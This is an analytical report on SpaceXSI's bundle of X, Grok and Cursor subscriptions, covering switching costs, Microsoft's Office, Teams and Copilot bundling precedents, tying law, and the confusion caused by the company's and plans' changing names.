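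Teams have more to move than a single developer does. They may have connected the agent to their other software, written shared instructions for it and trained staff to use it. Even the change of name creates a little work, since developers who call the agent by typing @Cursor must switch to @Build by December 7 (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). A team that keeps its code on SpaceXSI's hosting service would have to move the code too. The code should be easy to copy if the service uses Git, as most code hosts do, but comments and review records may not come with it.

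According to Smith, SpaceX wants customers to pay for their coding tool, chatbot and social media account through a single charge. One bill is convenient, but if the accounts are combined, a problem with one product could affect another. SpaceXSI invites customers to combine their accounts but did not explain in the launch announcement whether a suspension on X would also cut off access to Cursor. People who earn a living with Cursor may want to find out before combining their accounts.

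Losing the X features is a fairly small obstacle to leaving the bundle. A Premium subscriber who stops using Cursor can move down to Plus, save $22 a month and keep the checkmark and creator tools, though she would see some advertisements again and lose Grok Bot. Her followers may keep her on X for years, but she can cancel altogether and still post and reply on the Free tier.

Monthly subscribers can decide each month whether to stay. An annual plan costs as much as ten monthly payments, so someone who leaves before the tenth month without a refund would have paid less on the monthly plan. Unspent top-up credit adds to the loss. A careful customer can avoid both losses by paying monthly and buying credit in small amounts.

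Existing customers who give up Cursor Pro to join the bundle may not be able to get it back, because Cursor no longer sells its old plans to new customers. If they wait, they lose only the temporary offers that SpaceXSI makes to people who switch. Owen (2026), in *What The X Subscription bundle means for developers*, advises developers to keep their plans until they can see exactly what each tier includes. His site earns commissions through affiliate links, but the advice is sound for anyone who uses the old Claude allowance.

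### What customers did when Cursor raised prices

Companies had already tested how hard it was to leave Cursor. In 2025, Cursor moved most customers to usage-based billing, and some faced much higher bills at renewal in 2026. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Information, reports that renewal prices rose to about five times the previous year's for the drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva. Emmanuel Frenehard, Sanofi's chief digital officer, said he might not renew because he got a better deal with Claude Code.

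An IT consulting firm's negotiations suggest that Cursor had little bargaining power. The firm had paid about $200,000 for 800 licences in the year to May. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, and the firm bargained it down to $250,000.

| | Total for the year | Per licence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous contract | $200,000 | $250 |
| Cursor's first demand | $1,500,000 | $1,875 |
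| Agreed price | $250,000 | $312.50 |

If a competitor had charged the old price and each developer's time cost $60 an hour, switching would have saved money under Cursor's first demand unless each developer lost more than 27 hours in the move. The agreed increase was worth only about one hour per developer, so avoiding it did not justify much disruption. Cursor asked for a 650% rise and settled for 25%, so it apparently did not believe that switching costs would keep the firm as a customer at the higher price.

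The firm renewed its Cursor contract, but it also expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing in 2025. That is 40 times its new Cursor bill, although the Anthropic figure may include work other than coding. Economists call using competing services side by side multi-homing. A supplier can keep a customer who does this and still lose most of the growth in that customer's spending.

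Customers had also begun to leave before these renewals. Valon, a mortgage technology company, publicly abandoned Cursor in February, which Futurum Group said prompted a wave of sceptical commentary. Some companies replaced the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, with a free open-source one. According to Constantin, this cut their AI coding bills by 97% in the best case.

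These accounts come from dissatisfied customers, several of whom were planning to leave but had not yet done so. Cursor's revenue shows no general exodus. It brought in $608 million between August 14 and September 30, as 凤凰网 reports from SpaceX's financial accounts. At that rate it would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, more than even Sacra's estimate of $4 billion in May. Some of the growth may come from the higher prices, so revenue does not show how many customers stayed.

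Someone paying $30 a month cannot bargain like a large company, but has much less to move and can try another tool without a security department's approval. For most individual subscribers, paying monthly is probably better protection than any promise about future prices.

### A subscription for any editor

SpaceXSI limits its pool to its own products, and OpenAI and Google also control which outside programs work with their subscriptions. The software developer Manton Reece noted in *More on Cursor* (2026) that a $20 OpenAI subscription worked in Apple's Xcode editor and in OpenClaw, an agent program, but not in Cursor.

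Reece, who does not use Cursor, saw OpenAI's announcement as part of a wider problem. Developers could pay Cursor for OpenAI's models or connect an API key and pay for each token. He wanted a third option, a flat-rate subscription that any editor could accept without a special deal between the two companies. He argued that paying by the token makes it hard to predict what a piece of work will cost.

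Such a subscription would remove much of the reason to choose an editor for its included models. A developer could keep her editor and change only the company that supplies the model. The subscription would also protect her from disputes like the one between OpenAI and SpaceX, as long as model makers could not exclude particular editors.

Model makers have little incentive to let subscribers spend their allowance in a close competitor's product. When OpenAI sells usage below list price for Codex, its own coding tool, it gains a user. If subscribers could spend the same allowance in Cursor, OpenAI would be subsidising SpaceX's product. Heavy use is also expensive to serve, as Reece acknowledged when he compared AI with Netflix, which charges the same however much a customer watches. He expects falling costs to make a flat rate easier to sustain.

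SpaceXSI could try the idea on its own by letting subscribers use their Grok pool in other companies' editors. This might win developers who like Grok but prefer another tool. It would also remove one of the main reasons to open Cursor.

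## Microsoft's bundles: Office, Teams and Copilot

Microsoft has been adding products to its office software for more than 35 years. It began selling Word, Excel and PowerPoint together around 1990, put the messaging program Teams into its business subscriptions in 2017, and added the AI assistant Copilot to its household plans in 2024. Competitors complained about the first two bundles, and a consumer regulator sued Microsoft over the third.

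### How a bundle can keep competitors out

The earlier profit example had only one seller, but a bundle can also protect a seller's existing sales when a competitor might enter the market. Barry Nalebuff's *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004) analyses a company with market power in two products and a rival that makes only one of them. A customer who wants the product the rival doesn't make has to buy the company's bundle, so she gets the other product too and has little reason to pay the rival for another version.

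In the earlier example, a company sold two products that cost nothing to supply, customers' values for each were spread evenly from $0 to $20, and the best separate price was $10. A rival with an equally good version of the second product can charge slightly less and take all of that product's buyers, collecting about $5 per potential customer. If the company sells only a bundle, at its best price of about $16.30, the rival does best by charging about $6 and collects only $2.20 per potential customer, mostly from people who have little use for the first product.

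If entering the market costs the rival $3 per potential customer, the bundle keeps it out. Even if the rival enters, the company earns $7.10 per potential customer with the bundle and only $5 by selling the products separately. Without a rival, bundling would add only 90 cents. This fits Nalebuff's conclusion that a bundle's protection against rivals can be worth more than the extra revenue from customers with different tastes. The calculation assumes the company keeps its price when the rival enters.

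A useful measure of a real bundle is how much a customer saves by going without the added product, because she can spend that much on a rival's version without paying more in total. If Office costs the same with and without Teams, she saves nothing, and a rival has to justify its full price. By this measure, SpaceXSI's prices leave competitors room to sell to people who want X's paid features, since moving from Premium down to Plus saves enough to pay for the $20 version of ChatGPT or Claude.

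### Office, WordPerfect and Lotus

In the late 1980s, WordPerfect was the leading word processor on personal computers and Lotus 1-2-3 the leading spreadsheet. Both ran on DOS, the text-based operating system that came before Windows. Microsoft released Office for the Macintosh in 1989 and for Windows in 1990. The package cost less than its programs bought individually. Microsoft kept selling them individually too, so this was mixed bundling.

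Suppose Word, Excel and PowerPoint each cost $300 and the Office package cost $450. Someone who had already chosen Excel could get the other two for another $150. WordPerfect would have to cost less than that, or be clearly better, to win her as a customer.

Both competitors lost their lead during the 1990s. Novell bought WordPerfect in 1994 and sold it to Corel less than two years later for a small fraction of what it had paid. IBM bought Lotus in 1995, mainly for its Notes software. Economists disagree about how much of this decline the bundle caused.

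Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999) that Microsoft won mainly because it had better products. They compared magazine reviews with market shares and found that Word and Excel gained customers when they got better reviews than their rivals. Lotus and WordPerfect were late to release Windows versions, and reviewers found the first ones disappointing. Word and Excel also led on the Macintosh before they led on PCs. Microsoft did not own the Macintosh operating system, so control of Windows cannot explain that earlier success.

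Windows may still have helped Microsoft on PCs. Novell sued Microsoft in 2004, alleging that it had withdrawn technical features of Windows 95 that WordPerfect's programmers were relying on. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2013 because the company had no legal duty to share those features with a competitor. The ruling does not settle how much their withdrawal hurt WordPerfect.

Neil Gandal, Sarit Markovich and Michael Riordan studied the bundle in *Ain't It "Suite"?* (2018), using market data from the 1990s. They found that people who valued word processors highly also tended to value spreadsheets highly. Buyers put extra value on getting the two as a suite, and they preferred Microsoft's products to its competitors'. Both the bundle and product quality therefore seem to have mattered. Lotus and WordPerfect's owners also sold suites, but this didn't stop Microsoft. The bundle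 probably extended a lead that Microsoft was already gaining with Word and Excel.

SpaceXSI has less to gain from this effect. An office worker might paste an Excel chart into a Word report, but a checkmark on X doesn't help a developer write code. Grok and Cursor fit together better because they share models and a usage pool. However, Office's main programs were competitive when the bundle became popular, whereas Grok was behind in coding, as Musk conceded. Newer Grok models may have narrowed that gap, but a developer who still prefers Claude gains little from getting Grok in the same package.

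### Teams and Slack

Microsoft launched Teams in March 2017 as part of its Office 365 business subscriptions, at no extra charge. In 2020, the cheapest paid plan for Slack, the leading office messaging program, cost $6.67 per person a month with annual billing. A company with 1,000 employees that already had Teams through Office 365 would have paid about $80,000 a year to add Slack.

Teams overtook Slack in about two years. Slack reported 10 million daily users in January 2019 and 12 million that autumn. Microsoft reported 13 million for Teams in July 2019, 44 million in March 2020 and 145 million in April 2021. Much of that growth came after the pandemic closed offices and companies needed video meetings, which Teams offered along with messaging. Slack's revenue still rose by 43% in the year to January 2021, so Teams was winning most of the new users while Slack kept many of its existing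 ones.

Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to Office, which already dominated its market, according to *Microsoft slips unscathed through EU competition probe after promising to unbundle Teams*. Tying means requiring customers to buy one product to get another. The law firm Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle?* reports that the Commission was concerned Microsoft had been abusing a dominant position in this way since at least April 2019.

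Microsoft began selling business suites without Teams in Europe in October 2023. The European Commission considered this insufficient, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains, and Microsoft risked a fine of up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover. Microsoft offered further commitments in May 2025, and the Commission gave competitors and customers a month to comment on them. After that consultation, Microsoft agreed to widen the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50%, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. The Commission accepted the revised offer on September 12, 2025, and closed the case without finding that Microsoft had broken the law.

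The price difference matters because an earlier remedy failed without one. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Media Player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and almost nobody bought the one without Media Player.

This time, Reuters reported that leaving out Teams cut the price by €1 to €8 per user a month, depending on the suite. Microsoft 365 F3, a plan for frontline staff such as shop workers, costs €1 less without Teams, according to Microsoft's *Evolving our productivity offerings*. A company with 1,000 people on that plan would save €12,000 a year, far too little to pay for Slack. A saving of €8 per user would total €96,000 a year, which could cover a plan at Slack's 2020 price.

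Microsoft also promised to let competing programs work with important functions of its software, and to let customers move their messages out of Teams. These two commitments last ten years and the others seven, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Microsoft's Teams pledges satisfy EU commission*. For five years, European customers with multi-year contracts can switch to a suite without Teams at each annual order date.

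The remedy came late for Slack, which Salesforce had agreed to buy in December 2020. By the time the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitments, many offices had been using Teams for years. An employer can in principle export its messages and cancel Teams, but it also has to retrain its staff.

SpaceXSI cannot copy the way Teams spread. Microsoft sold to employers, so one decision by an IT department could give thousands of people Teams at once. Most buyers of The X Subscription's listed plans choose for themselves or for a small team. Each extra Teams message also costs Microsoft very little, so it could welcome heavy use. If millions of X subscribers suddenly took up Cursor, SpaceXSI would face a large computing bill or have to shrink the usage pool.

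### Copilot and the plan customers could not see

Copilot is the closest precedent for The X Subscription because Microsoft added AI to a subscription that people had bought for something else. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft announced that Australian subscribers to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family would get Copilot in programs such as Word and Excel, and that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal.

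| Australian plan | Before, per year | With Copilot, per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 (about 45%) |
| Family | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 (29%) |

Subscribers could also keep their old features at the old price, without Copilot, by moving to a plan called Classic. Microsoft's two emails to subscribers did not mention this plan. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), subscribers could find it only by going to their account settings, choosing to cancel their subscription and continuing to the next page. *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* says that reports from consumers were critical in bringing the Classic plan to the ACCC's attention.

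The regulator sued Microsoft on October 27, 2025, on behalf of about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which opened the case, alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plan deliberately, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of Copilot. If all 2.7 million had renewed for a year at the new price, Microsoft would have collected an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, depending on how many had the Family plan. The actual amount is lower, since some people cancelled or found Classic.

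Microsoft apologised in November 2025. It said it "fell short of our standards" and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year, as the Australian law firm Maddocks (2025) reported. The refunds covered payments made after November 30, 2024, according to The Nightly's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. The offer was not a settlement, and the regulator continued to seek penalties. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of several amounts, including A$50 million and three times the benefit from the breach, so it would exceed A$50 million if the benefit were above about A$17 million.

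Microsoft admits that the emails left out Classic but denies that they misled anyone. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) sets out the company's main arguments. Microsoft contends that subscribers should expect a software subscription to change as new features become available. It describes Classic as a temporary offer to keep people who were about to leave, and says it therefore did not need to advertise the offer to everyone. It also points to the wording in its emails about managing or cancelling a subscription, and to a January 2025 blog post that mentioned the Classic plans.

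Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed. A subscription can change over time, but that does not explain why an email about the customer's options left out a cheaper one. A blog post is also a weak answer if most subscribers read only the renewal notice. The court had not ruled by July 20, 2026, so the regulator's account of Microsoft's motive remains an allegation.

Italy's competition authority also opened an investigation in June 2026 into whether Microsoft gave consumers clear information about the price rise, out of concern that it had provided the information in fragments. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is examining whether renewal messages misled customers, but its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* states that the authority has made no finding.

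### How many people use Copilot

Microsoft's sales figures are better evidence of what customers pay than of what they use. In the quarter ending in June 2025, revenue from consumer 365 subscriptions was 20% higher than a year earlier, while the number of subscribers had grown 8% to 89 million. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose about 11%. The price increase had not yet reached every subscriber, because annual subscribers do not pay more until they renew. Microsoft evidently kept most of its customers, but the added revenue includes payments from people who never opened Copilot.

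Business sales are a better indication of demand, because Microsoft sold companies the full Copilot as an optional extra, initially at $30 per user a month. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats and more than 450 million paid seats for its business software, so about 3% of seats had the extra. That share may have grown since, and it leaves out people who use the free Copilot Chat. Employers also have to weigh security and training as well as price. Still, more than two years after the full Copilot went on sale, few companies had bought it for all their staff.

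A police and fire pension fund sued Microsoft and four executives on June 12, 2026, alleging that the company had misled investors about Copilot (Romero, 2026, *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI*). Microsoft can contest these claims, so the seat numbers are firmer evidence of weak demand than the lawsuit is.

If SpaceX eventually reports millions of subscribers to The X Subscription, many could be people who wanted a checkmark and got Grok and Cursor with it. The number who use the coding agent every week would be a better measure of demand, although a large number would also mean higher computing costs. Microsoft limited its own computing costs in household plans with monthly AI credits, which work somewhat like SpaceXSI's usage pool.

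Microsoft moved existing subscribers to the more expensive plan unless they acted, so it could collect more from anyone who ignored the emails. SpaceXSI has so far left existing subscribers on their old plans unless they choose to switch. This slows growth, because inattentive customers bring in no extra money, but it avoids the complaint at the centre of the Australian case. The risk of a similar complaint would rise if SpaceXSI later retired the old plans and told Cursor Pro subscribers that they had to accept the bundle or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper option that still existed.

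### What a tying case would have to prove

Consumer law asks whether a seller told customers the truth about their choices. The law on tying asks whether the seller used power in one market to weaken competition in another. Details differ between countries, but American and European cases usually turn on four elements:

1. The seller is offering two separate products, meaning that enough customers would want one without the other.
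2. It has market power in the first product, so customers cannot easily go elsewhere.
3. It compels those customers to take the second product as well.
4. The tie harms competition in the market for the second product.

A seller can also defend a tie by showing that it benefits customers, such as by making the products work better together. In 2001, an American appeals court told a lower court to weigh such benefits against the harm from Microsoft's tie between Windows and its web browser. The judges thought a stricter rule could discourage useful additions to software.

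The products in The X Subscription are clearly separate, because each already had its own paying customers.

Market power is much harder to prove. In 1984, the US Supreme Court rejected a tying claim against a hospital that required surgery patients to use one firm of anaesthetists, partly because only 30% of local patients went to that hospital. Cursor has several strong competitors, and a supplier with market power would not normally have to concede as much as Cursor did in its price talks with the IT consulting firm.

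Microsoft, by contrast, had between 20 million and 30 million users of its office software in British organisations in the 2025 financial year, according to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that the research firm Gartner put Microsoft 365's share of online office software for businesses at 77%. The provider has an interest in tighter rules for Microsoft, but the estimate comes from an outside firm.

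In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how the company does business (*Proposed decision*, 2026). A final decision is due by February 13, 2027. The investigation covers Copilot features for organisations and how Microsoft sells its products together. Designation does not require any wrongdoing, so the regulator could act on future bundles without first proving illegal tying.

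X is more likely than Cursor to have market power. Users cannot take their followers to another network, so a journalist or politician with a large following may feel unable to leave. But posting is free, and few users pay X for anything. Anyone bringing an antitrust case would have to show that X's paid features are a separate market, or that X uses its free network to push people towards Grok.

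Italy's competition authority investigated a similar practice at Meta, which began adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp in March 2025, PYMNTS reported. The authority was concerned that Meta, which it considered dominant in messaging apps, was imposing the assistant on people who might have chosen another. X also puts Grok inside its free app, where it reaches far more people than the paid plan does. A complaint modelled on the WhatsApp case would therefore fit the free app better than The X Subscription, but the complainant would still have to show that X dominates a market.

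Whether the plan forces customers to buy extra products depends on which product they want. For a new individual customer who wants only Cursor's paid editor, the plan looks like a tying arrangement, though existing customers and large companies have other options. Someone who wants only X's paid features must also take some Grok and Cursor usage, but the $8 price is no higher than X Premium's old starting price. Developers have more reason to complain than people who post on X, because access to the full editor has a higher price.

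Harm to competition is also hard to see at present. ChatGPT has many times Grok's audience, and Claude Code had overtaken Cursor before the acquisition. Even if one in 20 of X's 4.4 million subscribers writes code, and all those who do stopped buying other tools, competitors would lose only 220,000 potential customers. Many developers already use a competitor's agent alongside Cursor.

A stronger argument would concern Cursor, which many developers use every day and where SpaceXSI's pricing favours Grok over Claude. If Cursor became the main way to reach professional programmers, this pricing could weaken other model makers even if their models remained available there. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI can sell directly to the same developers through their own coding agents and subscriptions.

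The three Microsoft cases also differ from The X Subscription in how many people were already paying before the company added anything:

| | Established product | Customers already paying for it | Added product | Marginal cost of the addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, from about 1990 | Word or Excel | All users of legal copies, though competitors led on PCs at first | The other programs in the suite | Close to zero | Office displaced WordPerfect and Lotus, helped by better products |
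| Teams, from 2017 | Office 365 for business | All subscribers | Messaging and video meetings | Low | Teams overtook Slack; Microsoft agreed to sell cheaper suites without it |
| Copilot, from 2024 | Microsoft 365 for households | All subscribers | AI assistant | Computing power for each request, limited by credits | Higher revenue per subscriber; Australian lawsuit undecided in July 2026 |
| The X Subscription, from October 2026 | X | About 0.8% of X and Grok's monthly users | Grok, Grok Bot and Cursor | Computing power for each request, limited by the usage pool | No subscriber figures yet |

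## Confusion over the names of the company and its plans

Microsoft's Australian subscribers had trouble finding the cheaper plan. SpaceXSI lists all its tiers on one page, but three of the four paid tiers have names that customers knew from older plans with different prices. The company also changed its name twice in 2026.

### From Twitter and xAI to SpaceXSI

Musk changed Twitter's name to X in July 2023, the same year he founded xAI. Nieman Lab's *If other media companies thought about brand equity* (2023) mocked him for throwing away "more than a decade of brand equity", the value a name has because people recognise it. More than three years later, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) still described X as "formerly Twitter".

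xAI still had its old name when SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. On May 6, Musk wrote that he would dissolve it as a separate company and that it would "just be SpaceXAI", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The new name appeared on the company's website that day, in a statement about renting computing capacity to Anthropic. The company changed its logo and its account on X two months later, on July 6. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) noted that the social network now came under the SpaceXAI brand too, while SpaceX kept a separate account for its rockets and satellites.

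The second change came three months later, on October 4, when Musk posted "No more AI", followed by "SI" and "It's better". When a user asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, he said it would. He gave no further reason, but Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the decision to President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that "super" was much more accurate and complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then ordered federal departments to use the new term in their letters, websites and reports, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). The order applied to the government, so SpaceX did not have to follow it.

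Musk posted a screenshot of the renamed account on October 10, according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Two days later the company, calling itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, launched The X Subscription on a website still at x.ai.

On October 20, SpaceX reported results for its AI segment under the name Super Intelligence. Gerut explained that the segment includes X's advertising and the computing power that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Someone who reads about Super Intelligence's revenue could easily credit Grok with money that came mostly from renting out processors. The name is also confusing because AI researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and the company's name should not be taken as a promise of such a system.

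On November 30, SpaceXSI renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. Until then, Grok Build had been the company's separate coding tool for the terminal, and the price list for The X Subscription listed Grok Build and Cursor separately. A buyer who reads an October guide to the plan in December therefore has to work out which product "Grok Build" refers to.

Even the seller's name varies. Moon (2026), in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*, used X in the headline and SpaceXSI in the summary, while Smith called it SpaceX's bundle. All three names are defensible. The price page adds a fourth, X Subscription Corp., and usefully warns that subscriptions from any other seller may be fraudulent. But a customer who gets an email about her SpaceXAI account, for example, has to know the company's recent history to judge whether the message is genuine.

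### Old plan names at new prices

Before October, X, Grok and Cursor each had their own range of plans. SpaceXSI built the new range largely from words that were already in use:

| Word | Earlier plan | Earlier monthly price | Price in The X Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | X Premium+ | $40 | $8 |
| Premium | X Premium | $8 | $30 |
| Premium | Cursor's larger team seat | $120 | $30 |
| Super | SuperGrok | $30 | $100 |
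| Ultra | Cursor Ultra | $200 | $200 |

The name Premium causes the most confusion because the $8 plan once called Premium now has a close equivalent called Plus. A screen leaked before the launch showed the two names swapped, so SpaceXSI may have considered keeping Premium as the name of the lowest plan. The price page adds to the confusion by listing a "Premium checkmark" among the benefits of Plus.

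X's most expensive plan used to be Premium+, but Plus is now the cheapest paid tier. Someone who remembers only that she had "the plus one" could choose Plus and end up with more advertisements and no Grok Bot. Super sounds like short for SuperGrok, but Premium is the tier that includes SuperGrok's benefits, at the same $30 that SuperGrok cost.

Ultra is the clearest of the four names. Cursor's old Ultra plan also cost $200, Google sells an Ultra plan at that price, and Anthropic's $200 plan, formerly Max 20x, has been called Ultra since the end of October. But a developer who chooses the new Ultra plan based on an old Cursor review will not get the allowance for Claude and other third-party models that the old plan included.

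Suppose a writer paid $8 a month for X Premium until she cancelled in the summer. In December she wants her checkmark and creator tools back, finds a tier called Premium labelled "Most popular", and subscribes for $30 a month. Plus has the features she wanted and would cost her $22 less a month, or $264 less over a year of monthly payments. The extra money buys her things she was not looking for, including Grok Bot and fewer advertisements.

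She could have avoided this by reading to the bottom of the page, where SpaceXSI recommends Plus for people who mainly publish on X and Premium for people new to AI. The cheaper tier is also right beside the one she chose, so she would have a much weaker complaint than the Australians whose emails from Microsoft left out the cheaper plan. If she pays monthly, she can switch to the cheaper tier before the next renewal.

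Existing subscribers are less likely to buy the wrong plan, because they can keep the one they have. But two kinds of Premium are therefore in use at once, and a subscriber who tells another that Premium includes Cursor may be wrong about the other person's plan. Help pages and support staff will have to distinguish between the two for as long as SpaceXSI keeps the old plans.

### What people have written about the names

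Most of the published criticism concerns the company's name. Gizmodo (2026), however, welcomed the change to SpaceXAI in July as "a massive win for clarity", since its writer would no longer have to explain how xAI was related to SpaceX. In The Verge's *X ai* (2026), Jay Peters did not think SpaceXAI was a good name, but thought it made some sense after the merger. A reader called tuff_ghost joked about X becoming "SpaceX X by XAi".

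The October change got a worse reception. Frank wrote that SpaceXSI "rolls off the tongue like Lake Amerigo Vespucci". At TechSpot, Rob Thubron warned that another new name so soon after the last "could confuse a lot of people". He also saw little sign that people outside the government and a couple of technology billionaires were using the term "super intelligence", which "SI" stands for, and he did not expect that to change.

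Few people seem to have published a view on the names of the new tiers. Parvez's complaint in November about a "jumble" of subscriptions referred to the range of plans that gave access to Grok Bot. These opinions come from a handful of technology writers, who use the names every day and notice changes that most customers may ignore. Confusion among customers is plausible, but nobody has published a survey of buyers or a count of people who chose the wrong tier.

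### The case for one name

The old range of plans was also hard to follow. X, Grok and Cursor together had nine paid plans for individuals, not counting Cursor's cheap plan in India, while The X Subscription has four. When Grok Bot came out in August, the newsletter writer roo found no single page listing every plan that offered it, and compiled a table from the company's price list and news coverage in *grok bot cursor infrastructure*. A new customer can now get Grok Bot with Premium or any higher plan.

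A single plan also gives SpaceXSI one product to advertise. Previously, X Premium+ and SuperGrok both offered access to Grok, so an advertisement for one could take customers from the other. Now the company can advertise the same plan to frequent posters and programmers, and let them choose a price. Its launch announcement described the plan as covering "the full path from thinking and creating to building and sharing". Few customers will want to do all of this, but the description is easier to fit in an advertisement than an explanation of three separate product ranges.

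Jordan Servan took a similar view in Begeek's *The X Subscription* (2026). He thought SpaceXSI wanted to make its offer easier to understand and win more subscribers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Combining accounts should give customers one payment and one place to check their remaining usage. Small companies would have fewer invoices to process.

These are good reasons to sell one plan but weaker reasons for the names of its tiers, because SpaceXSI could have had the same benefits without reusing the word Premium at almost four times the price. Although the change was meant to simplify the plans, the company has to support thirteen paid plans for individuals, four more than before, until the last subscribers leave the old ones.

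### Selling to companies under the X and Grok names

Names may matter more to business customers than to individuals, because an employee who wants a tool often has to justify it to someone else. SpaceX is trying to win these customers. Constellation Research described Grok Bot as part of SpaceX's push into business software, which the company discussed at length on its second-quarter earnings call.

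Cursor had the best reputation of the bundle's products among business buyers, who by Sacra's estimate already provided most of its revenue. A team that approved Cursor in the spring, when Anysphere owned it, now has an editor called Grok Build from SpaceXSI, and new teams buy the same editor through The X Subscription. The software is unchanged, but a manager may find it harder to explain to a finance department why engineers need a subscription named after a social network.

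Customers may hold the conduct of X and Grok against the editor. Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Four theories about the SpaceX*, his essay on xAI's merger with SpaceX, that xAI had faced a backlash for being reckless and irresponsible, and was "hardly a good brand name". This is his opinion of xAI, not evidence of what buyers think of Cursor. But by giving the editor the chatbot's name, SpaceXSI risked linking it to that reputation, and a bank that has never had a problem with Cursor might now ask about problems with Grok.

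OpenAI's planned withdrawal is the clearest case so far of one product's past causing trouble for another. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the conduct of X and xAI, not Cursor's. Cursor was affected because it shared an owner with them, and OpenAI would have objected whatever SpaceX called the editor. The two companies reached a new agreement two days after the editor became Grok Build, so the name evidently did not prevent a deal.

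It is too early to tell from sales figures whether companies are leaving Cursor because of its new owner. Revenue showed no sign of this in the first weeks after the purchase, but those weeks came before both The X Subscription and the change to Grok Build. Companies with annual contracts may also not reconsider until they have to renew. A fall in renewals during 2027 would be better evidence, although price and the quality of the models could also cause a fall.

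### HBO Max, Max and HBO Max again

The American media company Warner Bros. Discovery has already tried replacing a respected specialist name with a broader one. In May 2023 it renamed its streaming service HBO Max to Max, as it added reality shows and documentaries from its other service, Discovery+. Executives said people associated HBO with drama for adults, which might put off parents looking for children's shows. They also feared that using the HBO name for everything would weaken what it stood for.

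Two years later the company reversed the decision. It announced in May 2025 that the HBO Max name would return, and restored it on July 9. It argued that viewers wanted better programmes rather than more of them, and that the HBO name signalled quality.

The subscriber figures do not show that the name Max had failed. Warner Bros. Discovery's streaming subscribers fell from 97.6 million at the end of March 2023 to 95.8 million at the end of June, which the company attributed largely to people who had been paying for both services. By March 2025, when the service was still called Max, it had 122.3 million. Much of that growth came from launches in new countries, so it is weak evidence that the name helped. The company seems to have changed the name back because of how it wanted viewers to see the service, not because they were leaving.

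Both of its arguments would have favoured keeping Cursor's name. If a broad service can dilute a specialist brand, SpaceXSI had reason to keep a professional coding tool apart from a social network. If a trusted name helps customers recognise quality, the name Cursor was more useful among programmers than that of Grok, which was behind in coding when SpaceX agreed the option to buy Cursor. Warner Bros. Discovery was also more cautious in 2023, since it kept HBO as a label for HBO's own shows inside the app.

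The comparison with HBO is imperfect because HBO had been building its reputation since 1972, while Cursor had had three years. A developer can also test an editor on her own code in an afternoon, so she depends less on the name than a viewer deciding whether to start a ten-hour series. The confusion over plan names has no parallel at HBO Max. A viewer who mixed up Max and HBO Max still got the same service, whereas the writer who mixes up Premium and Plus pays nearly four times as much.
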